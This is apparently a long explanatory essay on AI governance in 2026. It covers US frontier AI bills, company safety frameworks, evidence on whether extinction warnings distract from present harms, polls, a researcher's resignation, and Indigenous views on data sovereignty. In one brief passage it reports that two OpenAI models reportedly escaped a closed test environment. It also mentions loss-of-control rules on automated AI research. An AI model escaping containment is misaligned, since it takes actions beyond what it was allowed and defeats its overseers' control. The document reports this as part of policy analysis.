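According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, administration officials who had spent months dismissing AI's threat to national security began to take it seriously in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

Congress had started to draft a broader law, the bipartisan Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft with a voluntary programme for testing models and a requirement that companies disclose mass layoffs related to AI. It would also have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought the damage to state laws outweighed its benefits. In July its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, turned part of it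 into the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent audits and transparency reports, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

In September a coalition called for stronger measures in a letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). It wrote that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, but also Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen, which usually campaign about ordinary harms to consumers, children and democracy. The coalition described further safety rules for children's chatbots as worth Congress's attention, but did not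 include them in the minimum it was asking for. This could be evidence that groups focused on extinction and groups focused on other harms can cooperate, or that they now do so on terms set by the first group.

By December three proposals were open. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Under all three a new regulator in the Commerce Department would organise tests of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The differences are considerable:

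- **FRONTIER Act, revised version.** Independent organisations would check the models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of this version.
- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would also use independent checkers, and developers would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models even before internal use. Models would have to meet official standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This discussion draft has one Republican backer.

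SAFE also deals with the scenario that most worries people like Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors and humans lose track of it. CAISI could require companies to stay within limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, but they object that most of the measures would take 18 months to start. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new session in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again.

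Trump's position has shifted back and forth. On 14 September the Associated Press reported him calling the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence under the director of national intelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China. Later that month Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

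Trump's administration has been stricter than that sounds. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's licensing plan would in effect formalize what the government already does, and report that the task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Intelligence officials are leading the response, whatever Trump believes about extinction, and he judges each rule partly by how it would affect the race with China.

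### How a frontier safety framework works

Many of these laws rest on rules that companies first wrote for themselves. A frontier safety framework is an "if–then" plan. In outline, it works like this:

1. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold. For example, the model might cross it by enabling a person with ordinary scientific training to do what otherwise takes an expert.
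3. Staff or outside specialists test the model, often during training as well as before release.
4. If the model crosses the threshold, or comes close, the company must add the matching safeguards. It might filter dangerous answers, monitor users, or guard the model's files more tightly against thieves.
5. If the safeguards are not ready, the company is supposed to delay release or stop training.

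A company's safety plan is useful partly because the company makes its promise before it has a finished product and competitors to worry about. But the same company usually chooses the threshold, runs the test and can rewrite the plan, which weakens the promise.

Most frameworks cover weapons, cyber attack and loss of control. *Whose Safety?* observes that most have no threshold for racial harm, so no safeguard starts when a model reinforces stereotypes or disadvantages Black users in housing, jobs or criminal justice. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions in the frameworks reviewed in the *International AI Safety Report*. The chipmaker Nvidia includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a compulsory ethics committee review of the model. Cohere, a Canadian developer, includes harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes.

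Companies might reply that the framework's format doesn't suit discrimination. The ability to design a pathogen may appear at some point as models improve, whereas a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one, and the harm depends on who uses it and for what. This argument has some merit. Developers also test for bias and have other documents that forbid some discriminatory uses, so leaving discrimination out of the framework doesn't mean they have no rules about it.

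Companies can set a threshold for discrimination. Since 1978, American regulators have generally treated it as evidence of adverse impact in hiring when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. If an AI system recommends 50 of every 100 white applicants for interview and 30 of every 100 Black applicants, the ratio is 60 percent, which is below the 80 percent threshold. A developer could run that test on its model as easily as many of the tests for dangerous capabilities. Nvidia and Cohere include discrimination in their frameworks, but the other companies have chosen not to.

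The omission matters more now that the frameworks have entered the law. In Seoul, the companies promised to publish them. A year and a half later, California required the largest developers to do so and banned them from making materially false statements about how they follow their frameworks. CSIS sees a consensus forming around this approach even though the political mood has changed. Like the Seoul promise, the legal duty concerns severe risks. The definition of those risks began inside a few companies, partly under the influence of AI safety researchers, and is now part of the law. This is one of the few cases where that community's ideas can be traced from document to document.

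### Two wider lists of risks

The *International AI Safety Report* uses "safety" to mean more than preventing extinction, and it covers more than most company frameworks do. Its 2026 edition deals with misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. It has sections on weapons and loss of control, but also on fraud and abusive fake images, unreliable systems, jobs and people's autonomy.

The report's 2026 edition is narrower than the January 2025 edition, which had separate sections on bias, privacy, the environment, copyright and the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks emerging at the frontier of AI's abilities, and none of those subjects has its own section among the risks. This could happen without anyone thinking bias unimportant, because old and well-documented harms tend to drop out once a panel decides to study what is new about the most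 advanced models.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* starts from people's rights instead. All 193 UNESCO member states adopted it in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. It covers gender, labour, education, culture and the environment. It says that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, that governments should help preserve Indigenous languages and knowledge, and that people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI. Although it had the widest scope and the most endorsements of these texts, no government has to follow it, and governments did not rush to build national institutes around it as they did after Bletchley.

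### The visibility gap

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), a team mostly at the Alan Turing Institute in London, make the most careful version of the complaint about these agendas. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, they argue that there is a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the dangers that leading governments discuss. Their examples are the Bletchley summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code for AI developers.

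One review collected 167 papers on the risks of large general-purpose models, 64 by following references from a core set and 114 by searching databases, with 11 found both ways. It sorted the problems into 14 categories at three levels, covering harms to individuals, societies and the natural world. Bias and discrimination appeared in a substantial share of the papers.

The three levels help explain why some harms are easy to miss. It is easier to measure the electricity a company uses to train a model than to see that AI has made a destructive mine more profitable, or that people preparing training data work in bad conditions several contractors away from the company that sells the product. Biased pictures may offend individuals and, in the millions, can entrench a prejudice. An official who asks only whether a model is technically safe will overlook these harms.

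The study's weakness is that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues coded the academic papers but not the declarations and laws. Their claim about government agendas therefore rests on their reading of a few initiatives. Their count of papers on present harms can show that plenty of evidence existed, but not that ministers ignored it. Their database search ended in July 2023, before the Bletchley summit. They also acknowledge that the search was not meant to be systematic, that they looked only at English-language work, and that many of the papers were preprints.

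The policy texts partly support critics who say the focus on extinction risk has made other harms hard to see. Neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul documents mention the people who label data, and energy use appears as a problem only in the Seoul documents. The critics' case is weaker on bias, which the governments at Bletchley named explicitly and which also appears in the Hiroshima code. The EU AI Act is a bigger problem for their general claim, since it is the most extensive AI law anywhere and most of it concerns the sort of harm they have in mind. Their argument is strongest when applied to particular institutions, above all the safety institutes and the company frameworks.

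Domínguez Hernández and colleagues also want policy to rest on evidence that people can already observe. That rule is sensible for most harms, but it would exclude extinction, because nobody could regulate after it happened.

### Which concern leads

Concerns about extinction and national security are hard to tell apart in the text of a rule, since both Yudkowsky and a defence ministry would welcome a clause on biological weapons. Rules about losing control of AI are a clearer sign of concern about extinction, and limits on AI systems that improve AI are clearer still, because someone worried only about terrorists or foreign hackers would have little reason to want either. Exemptions, delays and promises of investment are signs of concern about economic competition.

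| Text or institution | What leads |
|---|---|
| Bletchley and Seoul declarations | Catastrophic risk, including loss of control |
| Paris and New Delhi declarations | Access to AI and economic development |
| British and American institutes since 2025 | National security |
| EU AI Act | Product safety and fundamental rights |
| EU code of practice on systemic risk | Catastrophic risk and manipulation |
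| State frontier laws | Catastrophic risk, with a threshold far below extinction |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Loss of control, including automated AI research |
| Most company frameworks | Weapons, cyber attack and loss of control |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Human rights |

Almost by definition, catastrophic risk is the main concern of rules written specifically for the most advanced models, but it is not the main concern of AI governance as a whole. The proposal that goes furthest towards preventing extinction is still a draft, while European bans on some present harms have been in force since February 2025.

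National security has gained the most influence since then, but it may not help people who fear extinction. It gives them access to powerful officials, who may support tests and audits. But Wang warned in 2024 that presenting AI as a cold war with China could increase existential risk as well as reduce it, because the argument for controls on chips also justifies building faster. Trump's condition for accepting guardrails, that America must not fall far behind, is compatible with both.

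## Survey experiments and measures of public attention

Officials can tighten the rules on AI while dismissing talk of extinction, as Trump has done, so their decisions are a poor guide to what people worry about. The distraction hypothesis is about those worries, so researchers can test part of it by experiment. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

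### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, took the headlines and opening lines of real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that items on different topics would be written similarly. One group read five items about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

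Participants then rated statements about catastrophe, present harms and benefits. In Study 1 they rated AI's *capability*, meaning how likely it was to cause, or be able to cause, a problem. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this wording mixed up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately about *likelihood* (whether something would happen within ten years) and *impact* (how much it would matter if it did). Study 3 used all three measures.

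The participants were 3,000 Americans recruited in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons recruited in May, and 4,800 Americans recruited in June, all through the online panel Prolific. Nobody took part twice.

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which keeps researchers from choosing convenient ones after seeing the results. But even if the headlines had no effect, on average three or four of the 69 tests would pass the usual standard, a p-value below 0.05, by chance. Hoes and Gilardi therefore adjusted their p-values upwards, and the table gives the adjusted values.

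| Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5 scale) | +0.28 (p below 0.01) | not measured | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5 scale) | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | not measured | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10 scale) | not measured | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
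| Impact of present harms (1–10 scale) | not measured | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

People who read the extinction headlines thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, although this effect was less certain in Study 3, which repeated the question on a ten-point scale. In Study 1, they also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Perhaps a frightening story about AI makes people more willing to believe other bad things about it. The effect on present harms was smaller in Study 3 and could be due to chance.

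Participants also thought that present harms were more likely than catastrophe and that AI was more capable of causing them. Reading about human extinction did not reverse either ranking.

### The fall in Study 2

One result fits poorly with the paper's title. In Study 2, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but such a narrow miss is no reason to ignore the result. This measure is also the closest to the critics' concern that talk of extinction makes harms such as biased hiring software seem trivial.

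Study 3 had more participants and found a small rise. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect in that study between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. That range is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as Study 2's, but it allows for a small one. Participants in Study 3 also rated every statement in each category, whereas those in Study 2 rated one chosen at random, so Study 3's averages should be less noisy. But Study 3 recruited only Americans, so it could not have reproduced the fall in Study 2 if that fall came mainly from the British half of the sample.

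The impact scale is a bit suspect. Participants gave existential risks, present harms and AI's benefits about the same impact ratings. Few people would say on reflection that a threat to the whole species matters no more than misinformation, so many participants probably weren't comparing the outcomes when they chose a number.

Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that their experiments show no consistent evidence of distraction. The results make a large effect on ordinary readers unlikely.

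### Readers and decision-makers

The experiment took place in February 2024, after the pause letter, the one-sentence statement and a year of interviews about AI catastrophe. The control group read no headlines in the experiment, but its members had probably read many beforehand. If those warnings had already lowered concern about present harms in 2023, five more headlines might have no further effect, and the experiment would not detect the earlier drop.

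Participants could also rate everything highly, because the main measures did not make them choose. Only a ranking task in the first two studies did. A minister with time for one AI bill might rate discrimination at nine out of ten and still introduce the bill on catastrophe. Editors and funders face similar choices. The distraction argument depends on such choices, so an experiment on what individuals believe after a few minutes' reading tests only a small part of it.

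A longer exposure would help somewhat. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience before and after a Harvard book talk that March. It asked how large they thought the risk was, how confident they were, and how high a priority reducing it should be. But people who go to a talk on existential risk have chosen the subject, and a change in their answers would not show whether they now cared less about bias. An experiment on people who allocate resources would be more useful. For example, researchers could send editors or legislative staff different briefings, then ask them to divide a fixed number of pages or hearing days among topics.

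### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Before such experiments on headlines, the two sides mostly asserted their views about whether extinction risk distracted from other concerns. In late 2023, someone who worked in AI governance and leaned towards the safety side looked for evidence in public records and posted the results on an online forum for effective altruists.

Part of this forum analysis used Google searches. Its writer estimated how searches for various topics changed when searches about existential risk rose, after allowing for interest in AI in general. A rise of one standard deviation, a typical swing, went with these changes:

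- Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations.
- Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1.
- Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3.
- Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by 0.2, though this could be chance.

For most other topics and people, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The writer acknowledged that the model was certainly wrong, because other events also drive searches. For example, if authors sue an AI company in a week when nobody is discussing extinction, the resulting jump in copyright searches may appear in the model as evidence of a trade-off.

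Several well-known critics of AI companies, including Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023, when warnings about extinction were widespread. This is evidence that the critics kept their audience, but weaker evidence that the harms they study kept the public's attention. Reporters may have called them to respond to the extinction warnings, in which case their new followers heard them talk about extinction.

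The grants are stronger evidence. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. It also increased its yearly support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute. But these are only two recipients from one foundation, and foundations often plan grants many months ahead.

The forum analysis found the best evidence for crowding out at the Bletchley summit, where three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Overall, its writer thought the evidence suggested that existential risk had not so far distracted from other concerns. The analysis covered less than a year, and, like the evidence from Swoboda and colleagues, it mainly showed that interest in present harms had survived.

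### What the news covers

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) reports a count of stories about AI risks from news outlets in 27 countries. Risks to society were covered most, followed by risks to legal rights, risks to people's thinking, and risks from harmful content. Existential risk came fifth, ahead only of environmental risk. The researchers call existential risk "a small but not entirely insignificant part" of the coverage, and conclude that journalists paid more attention to harms that had already happened than to public figures' warnings about superintelligence.

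The story count is strong evidence that extinction risk did not dominate media coverage during the period studied. It is weaker evidence about influence, because it gives a front-page interview about human extinction the same weight as a short item on a faulty benefits system. The sample also included no outlets from Latin America.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares the share of each country's AI stories that dealt with each type of risk. The shares differed between countries for every type except privacy and security. These differences make it even harder to generalise about "the media", since a critic in one country and a sceptic in another could both be describing their own newspapers accurately.

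Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher quoted in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, says that some journalists put extinction claims first, which diverts attention from discrimination, inequality and AI's use of energy and water. Hoes and Gilardi likewise cite research on British headlines which found that alarmist coverage often raised existential themes. But the Reuters Institute article also cites several studies finding that industry mostly leads AI news and that critical voices do not dominate it. If so, stories about discrimination may be losing more space to product launches than to stories about extinction.

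The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. The researchers found fascination with ChatGPT, but more critical reporting than people had assumed.

### Belief without priority

Surveys of AI researchers are one reason journalists take extinction seriously. Hoes and Gilardi mention a much-quoted survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of human-level AI leading to an outcome such as extinction at 5 percent. A median that high means the concern reached well beyond Yudkowsky's readers. But the figure is based on personal judgements, as Loi and colleagues objected, and it doesn't show how many researchers would rank extinction above other problems. The survey at the Harvard talk in 2026 still used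 a 2023 survey of researchers as its benchmark for the size of the risk, although AI has changed a great deal since 2023.

Polls of the public form a longer series. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nearly half were very or somewhat concerned, though at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. YouGov (2023) asked again that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the result for late 2024. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares liberals and conservatives in September 2026.

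| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| September 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

Neither part of this pattern fits the simplest version of the proponents' account, that people worry more as AI improves. AI improved throughout 2023 and 2024, yet concern fell by ten points. AI kept improving after that, but only liberals became much more worried than in 2023, when 42 percent of them and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned. Party loyalties probably matter here, since a Republican president was dismissing the danger. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. As proponents would expect, 49 percent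 of the people in the 2024 survey who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, well above the average, although people are poor judges of how much they know.

Many people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction do not treat it as a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. Either they don't quite believe their own answer, or they don't think voting can do anything about it.

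More ordinary worries are more common:

- YouGov found early in 2026 that 84 percent of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83 percent about its effect on privacy, against 41 percent who feared that some technology would end the human race. The questions were about technology in general, not only AI.
- In April 2026, 64 percent told YouGov (2026) that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the United States.
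- Job loss was the top fear in a survey by Anthropic, among both Democrats (67 percent) and Republicans (62 percent). The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* gives the sample as 51,993 people, polled in late 2025. Anthropic has an interest in how people see its technology, but this is not an obviously flattering result.

Like the experiments, these figures show that extinction risk is prominent in American public opinion but does not dominate it. They offer little evidence, however, that the public shares the concerns of AI ethics researchers. Job losses and misinformation are present or near-term harms, but a person can worry about both without thinking about biased welfare software or the workers who label data.

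### September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 is the best recent case for testing whether extinction warnings draw attention away from other harms. Coxon, who had worked for about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for the problem. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that week that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction.

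*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the audiences for three similar resignation posts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

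The arguments hardly changed between the three posts, so the quality of the arguments can't explain a hundredfold difference in reach. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was more willing to listen because it had turned against data centres earlier in the year. He also describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others, whether it is true or false.

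Proponents can reply that someone who ignored Leike in 2024 had more reason to listen to Coxon because of what had happened since, even if the arguments were the same. In July, two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had then asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing development.

Two days after the resignation, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, responded with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He defended Coxon against personal attacks and, unlike critics who regard the warnings as marketing, accepted that people at these companies believe what they say. But he objected that nobody had convincingly explained how a superintelligent machine with a motive would kill every human, and that ten years of such warnings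 had made the companies richer and more powerful. Each time, he wrote, investors "toss in billions more". Swoboda and colleagues answered that argument by proposing ChatGPT as a simpler explanation for the investment.

Two weeks later, Branko Marcetic made the distraction argument more directly in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He thought the possibility of rogue AI was worth investigating, but wrote that people were so fixated on it that "we're forgetting AI is already causing real harm". His main example, from a CNN report, was an American military analyst who used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely listed components for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to board the ship, and planes had taken off before officials checked the report and cancelled the operation. Marcetic also wrote about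 air strikes that relied on AI to choose targets, and about students who no longer learn to think because they have AI write their essays.

The ship story is an odd example of a *present* harm to contrast with extinction, since the worry was a war between two nuclear powers. It fits Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative existential risk fairly well, and an AI safety researcher might have chosen the same example.

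Marcus and Marcetic both wrote as though public discussion had room for only one subject. The available figures on the episode don't establish whether coverage of present harms rose or fell. Lichtenberg counts views of individual posts, which include repeat visits and people scrolling past. Ground News' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Says AI Labs 'Gambling With Our Lives'* lists 448 articles about the resignation, some from small partisan newsletters, but doesn't count coverage of other stories. The large content analyses came out in 2025, too early to cover the episode.

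Marcetic's own links suggest that reporters had not dropped the subject. CNN published the story about the ship on 18 September, ten days after the resignation. He also links to articles on AI in education from the New York Times (15 September) and the Washington Post (22 September). Three articles can't establish a trend, and the same newsrooms might have published more such articles in a quieter month.

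Researchers could easily test this properly by counting stories about discrimination, surveillance, deepfakes, working conditions and jobs in a fixed set of outlets for several weeks on either side of 8 September. They would need both the number of stories and their share of all AI coverage. They should count data-centre stories separately, since those were already increasing for reasons unrelated to Coxon.

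Polls offer an indirect check on Hoes and Gilardi's results. Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In the September poll, published three weeks after the resignation, 53 percent expected more harm, little changed from March. Much as we would expect from those results, people became no less worried about AI in their own lives during the largest surge of attention to extinction so far. The same poll found 73 percent concerned about human survival, but this figure is not comparable with YouGov's series, because more people will agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race.

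When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. These answers don't separate present concerns from future ones, since a person could use AI to build a weapon that kills everyone. In October, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported a Chapman University survey in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change. Americans were therefore still afraid of these effects six weeks after Coxon's post. None of these polls asked about biased software or wrongful arrests, and in answers to a general question about daily life, a rise in concern about jobs could mask a fall in concern about discrimination.

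## Research and testimony by Indigenous peoples

National polls on AI seldom include enough Indigenous people to report their answers separately. The best evidence of their views comes from Indigenous researchers, organisations and governments, who often disagree with one another. UN Geneva's *Indigenous Peoples Day highlights AI's risks and opportunities* (2025) estimates that there are 476 million Indigenous people in 90 countries, with 5,000 cultures, so they are unlikely to share one view of AI.

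### Trust and refusal in Australia

Bronwyn Carlson and Tamika Worrell of Macquarie University in Sydney lead Relational Futures, a study of how Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people encounter AI. Dreher (2026) introduces it in *Relational futures* as the first empirical study of Indigenous people's use of AI. Thirty-six people answered an online survey and 22 took part in yarning circles, which are group conversations based on Aboriginal ways of sharing stories. People in a yarning circle largely decide what to discuss, so they can raise objections that a questionnaire would miss.

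*Been briefed* (Bledsoe, 2026) reports that participants used AI a lot but tended to have little confidence in it. Much of their distrust concerned the institutions that would use it. *No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility* (Carlson and Worrell, 2026) gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. The scheme spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months with no income, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The government could then demand repayment of benefits that the person had been entitled to. Robodebt used only simple arithmetic, and participants feared that AI would make such decisions faster and harder to question.

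Many participants were willing to refuse AI, though Carlson and Worrell stress that they weren't rejecting technology outright. Participants wanted to be able to say no to particular uses. Some hoped AI would improve access to services or help revive languages, and one said, "My biggest concern is that we get left behind".

Participants were bluntest about an "AI Elder". Carlson and Worrell showed them a picture of an older Indigenous man in high-tech gear and asked whether such a system could be useful, for instance in reconnecting people with their culture. Participants asked who the Elder would speak for and who it would answer to. Elders have authority because their communities know them and can hold them to their obligations over many years. The objection would stand even if all the system's answers were correct.

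The project's report, *Relational Futures* (2026), recommends:

- formal decision-making roles for Indigenous people in AI governance
- community control of data
- stricter regulation of AI in health, policing and social services
- protection of cultural knowledge
- limits on AI in care

None of these deals with extinction. Carlson and Worrell also write that the way forward is "less about slowing technology down" than about rethinking its purpose and whom it serves, which sets them apart from campaigners who want a pause.

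The study had at most 58 participants and has reported only initial findings, so it can't show how common these views are among roughly a million Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. It is better evidence of what kinds of objections people have. Carlson and Worrell also argue that if AI is safe for the people institutions watch most closely, it is far more likely to be safe for everyone. That is plausible for welfare software, but the study didn't test it, and the claim has little bearing on whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

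Other Indigenous people in Australia have been working on the same questions. *Envisioning Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander AI Futures Communique* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than forty researchers, practitioners, community members and allies. The meeting was at Macquarie and Worrell co-wrote the communique, so it isn't independent support for the study.

### Languages and cultural material

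Indigenous researchers began writing about AI well before ChatGPT. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, with members from New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific, held workshops in Hawaii in 2019 and published a position paper in 2020. They wanted developers to start from the customs of a particular place and community, and to respect Indigenous control of data. They also wanted ethical reviews to cover the hardware, from mineral mining to disposal, which would have made land part of AI ethics from the start.

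Some members of the group were more open to treating AI as a relation than the Australian participants in Relational Futures, who thought a machine could not carry the obligations of a relationship. In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite drew on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to ask how people might include AI in their circle of relationships.

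One essay from the position paper, by the Māori scholar Hēmi Whaanga, now appears online as the Stanford Humanities Center's *AI*. Whaanga cites a prediction that at least half of the world's languages could die out by the end of the century, and asks whether AI will speed up the loss. Whaanga leaves the question open, but hopes Indigenous people can shape AI to help their languages and knowledge.

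In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, ran a competition in which about 2,500 people recorded themselves reading Māori phrases. In ten days they produced roughly 310 hours of speech, which Te Hiku used to train software that transcribes spoken Māori. The software could help its staff work through an archive of recordings of elders. Te Hiku turned down an offer to buy the data and wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. As guardian, Te Hiku looks after the recordings for the people they came from and lets others use them only for the benefit of Māori.

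In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on audio from the internet. OpenAI's paper listed 1,381 hours of Māori audio, more than four times as much as Te Hiku had collected in its competition. Te Hiku's researchers called Whisper a case study in colonisation. They were mainly concerned about who would own and profit from the technology, because a company whose software handles Māori well could sell the language back to its speakers. OpenAI let anyone download Whisper for free, so Māori developers could use it, but nobody had asked Māori speakers whether they wanted to contribute.

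In July 2026 the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus made a similar complaint to the UN's Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (*EMRIP19*, 2026). Alexyss McClellan-Ufugusuku, an Uchinaanchu from the Ryukyu islands, delivered the statement, saying that Indigenous languages, oral histories, faces and community data were "already being scraped, digitized and compiled" without free, prior and informed consent. Such consent requires that a people understand a plan and be free to refuse it before it goes ahead. Whisper is stronger evidence than this general statement, because OpenAI published how many hours of audio it used.

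The evidence is weaker for visual art. In *Artificial Intelligence and Indigenous Peoples' Realities*, Tufan Chakma, who draws the struggles of Indigenous communities in Bangladesh, told Nina Sangma that people had often used his work without permission. Sangma, a Garo rights advocate who works for the Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact, expects image generators to make this worse. They may well, but Chakma describes people plagiarizing his work for T-shirts and other merchandise, which they could do without AI.

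### Control of data

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about them, their lands and their cultures. It goes further than privacy, which mainly protects individuals. A company could remove every name from a reserve's health records and still use the records to label the whole community a bad insurance risk. No single speaker can consent to the use of a language on behalf of everyone who speaks it.

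Since the late 1990s, First Nations in Canada have summed up their right to govern their own data as ownership, control, access and possession. Chan (2026), in *A First Nation community in Canada is using a data center*, describes how Wiikwemkoong Unceded Territory, a community of about 4,000 people in Ontario, is applying these principles. In 2025 it installed a data centre about the size of a single-car garage, and it has been moving its information there from a Microsoft data centre in Toronto, about 190 miles away. The files include health data, administrative documents and recordings of people speaking their Anishinaabe language. Chief Tim Ominika wants to stop anyone else from deciding what happens to the community's data.

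Physical possession helps because a community that rents storage depends on the owner's terms and on courts with authority over the owner. But a local disaster can destroy records kept locally. Wiikwemkoong lost some digital files in a 2022 flood and plans a backup centre on the mainland. Ominika would not disclose the cost of the projects, so it is hard to tell how many communities could afford similar ones.

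The Paul Ramsay Foundation's *Will AI close or widen the gap* mentions Australian examples of community-controlled AI, including telehealth services, ranger programmes and language centres with their own archives. These communities are building things with AI, which the usual portrayal of Indigenous people as its victims leaves out.

### Surveillance

Sangma's main example of surveillance is Manipur, a state in northeast India where authorities have been adopting facial recognition and drones during ethnic violence. A law gives the Indian army sweeping powers in "disturbed areas", many of which are Indigenous lands. Sangma asks which databases the new systems will use, and whether the systems are more likely to mark people as suspicious whose communities have a history of resisting the state.

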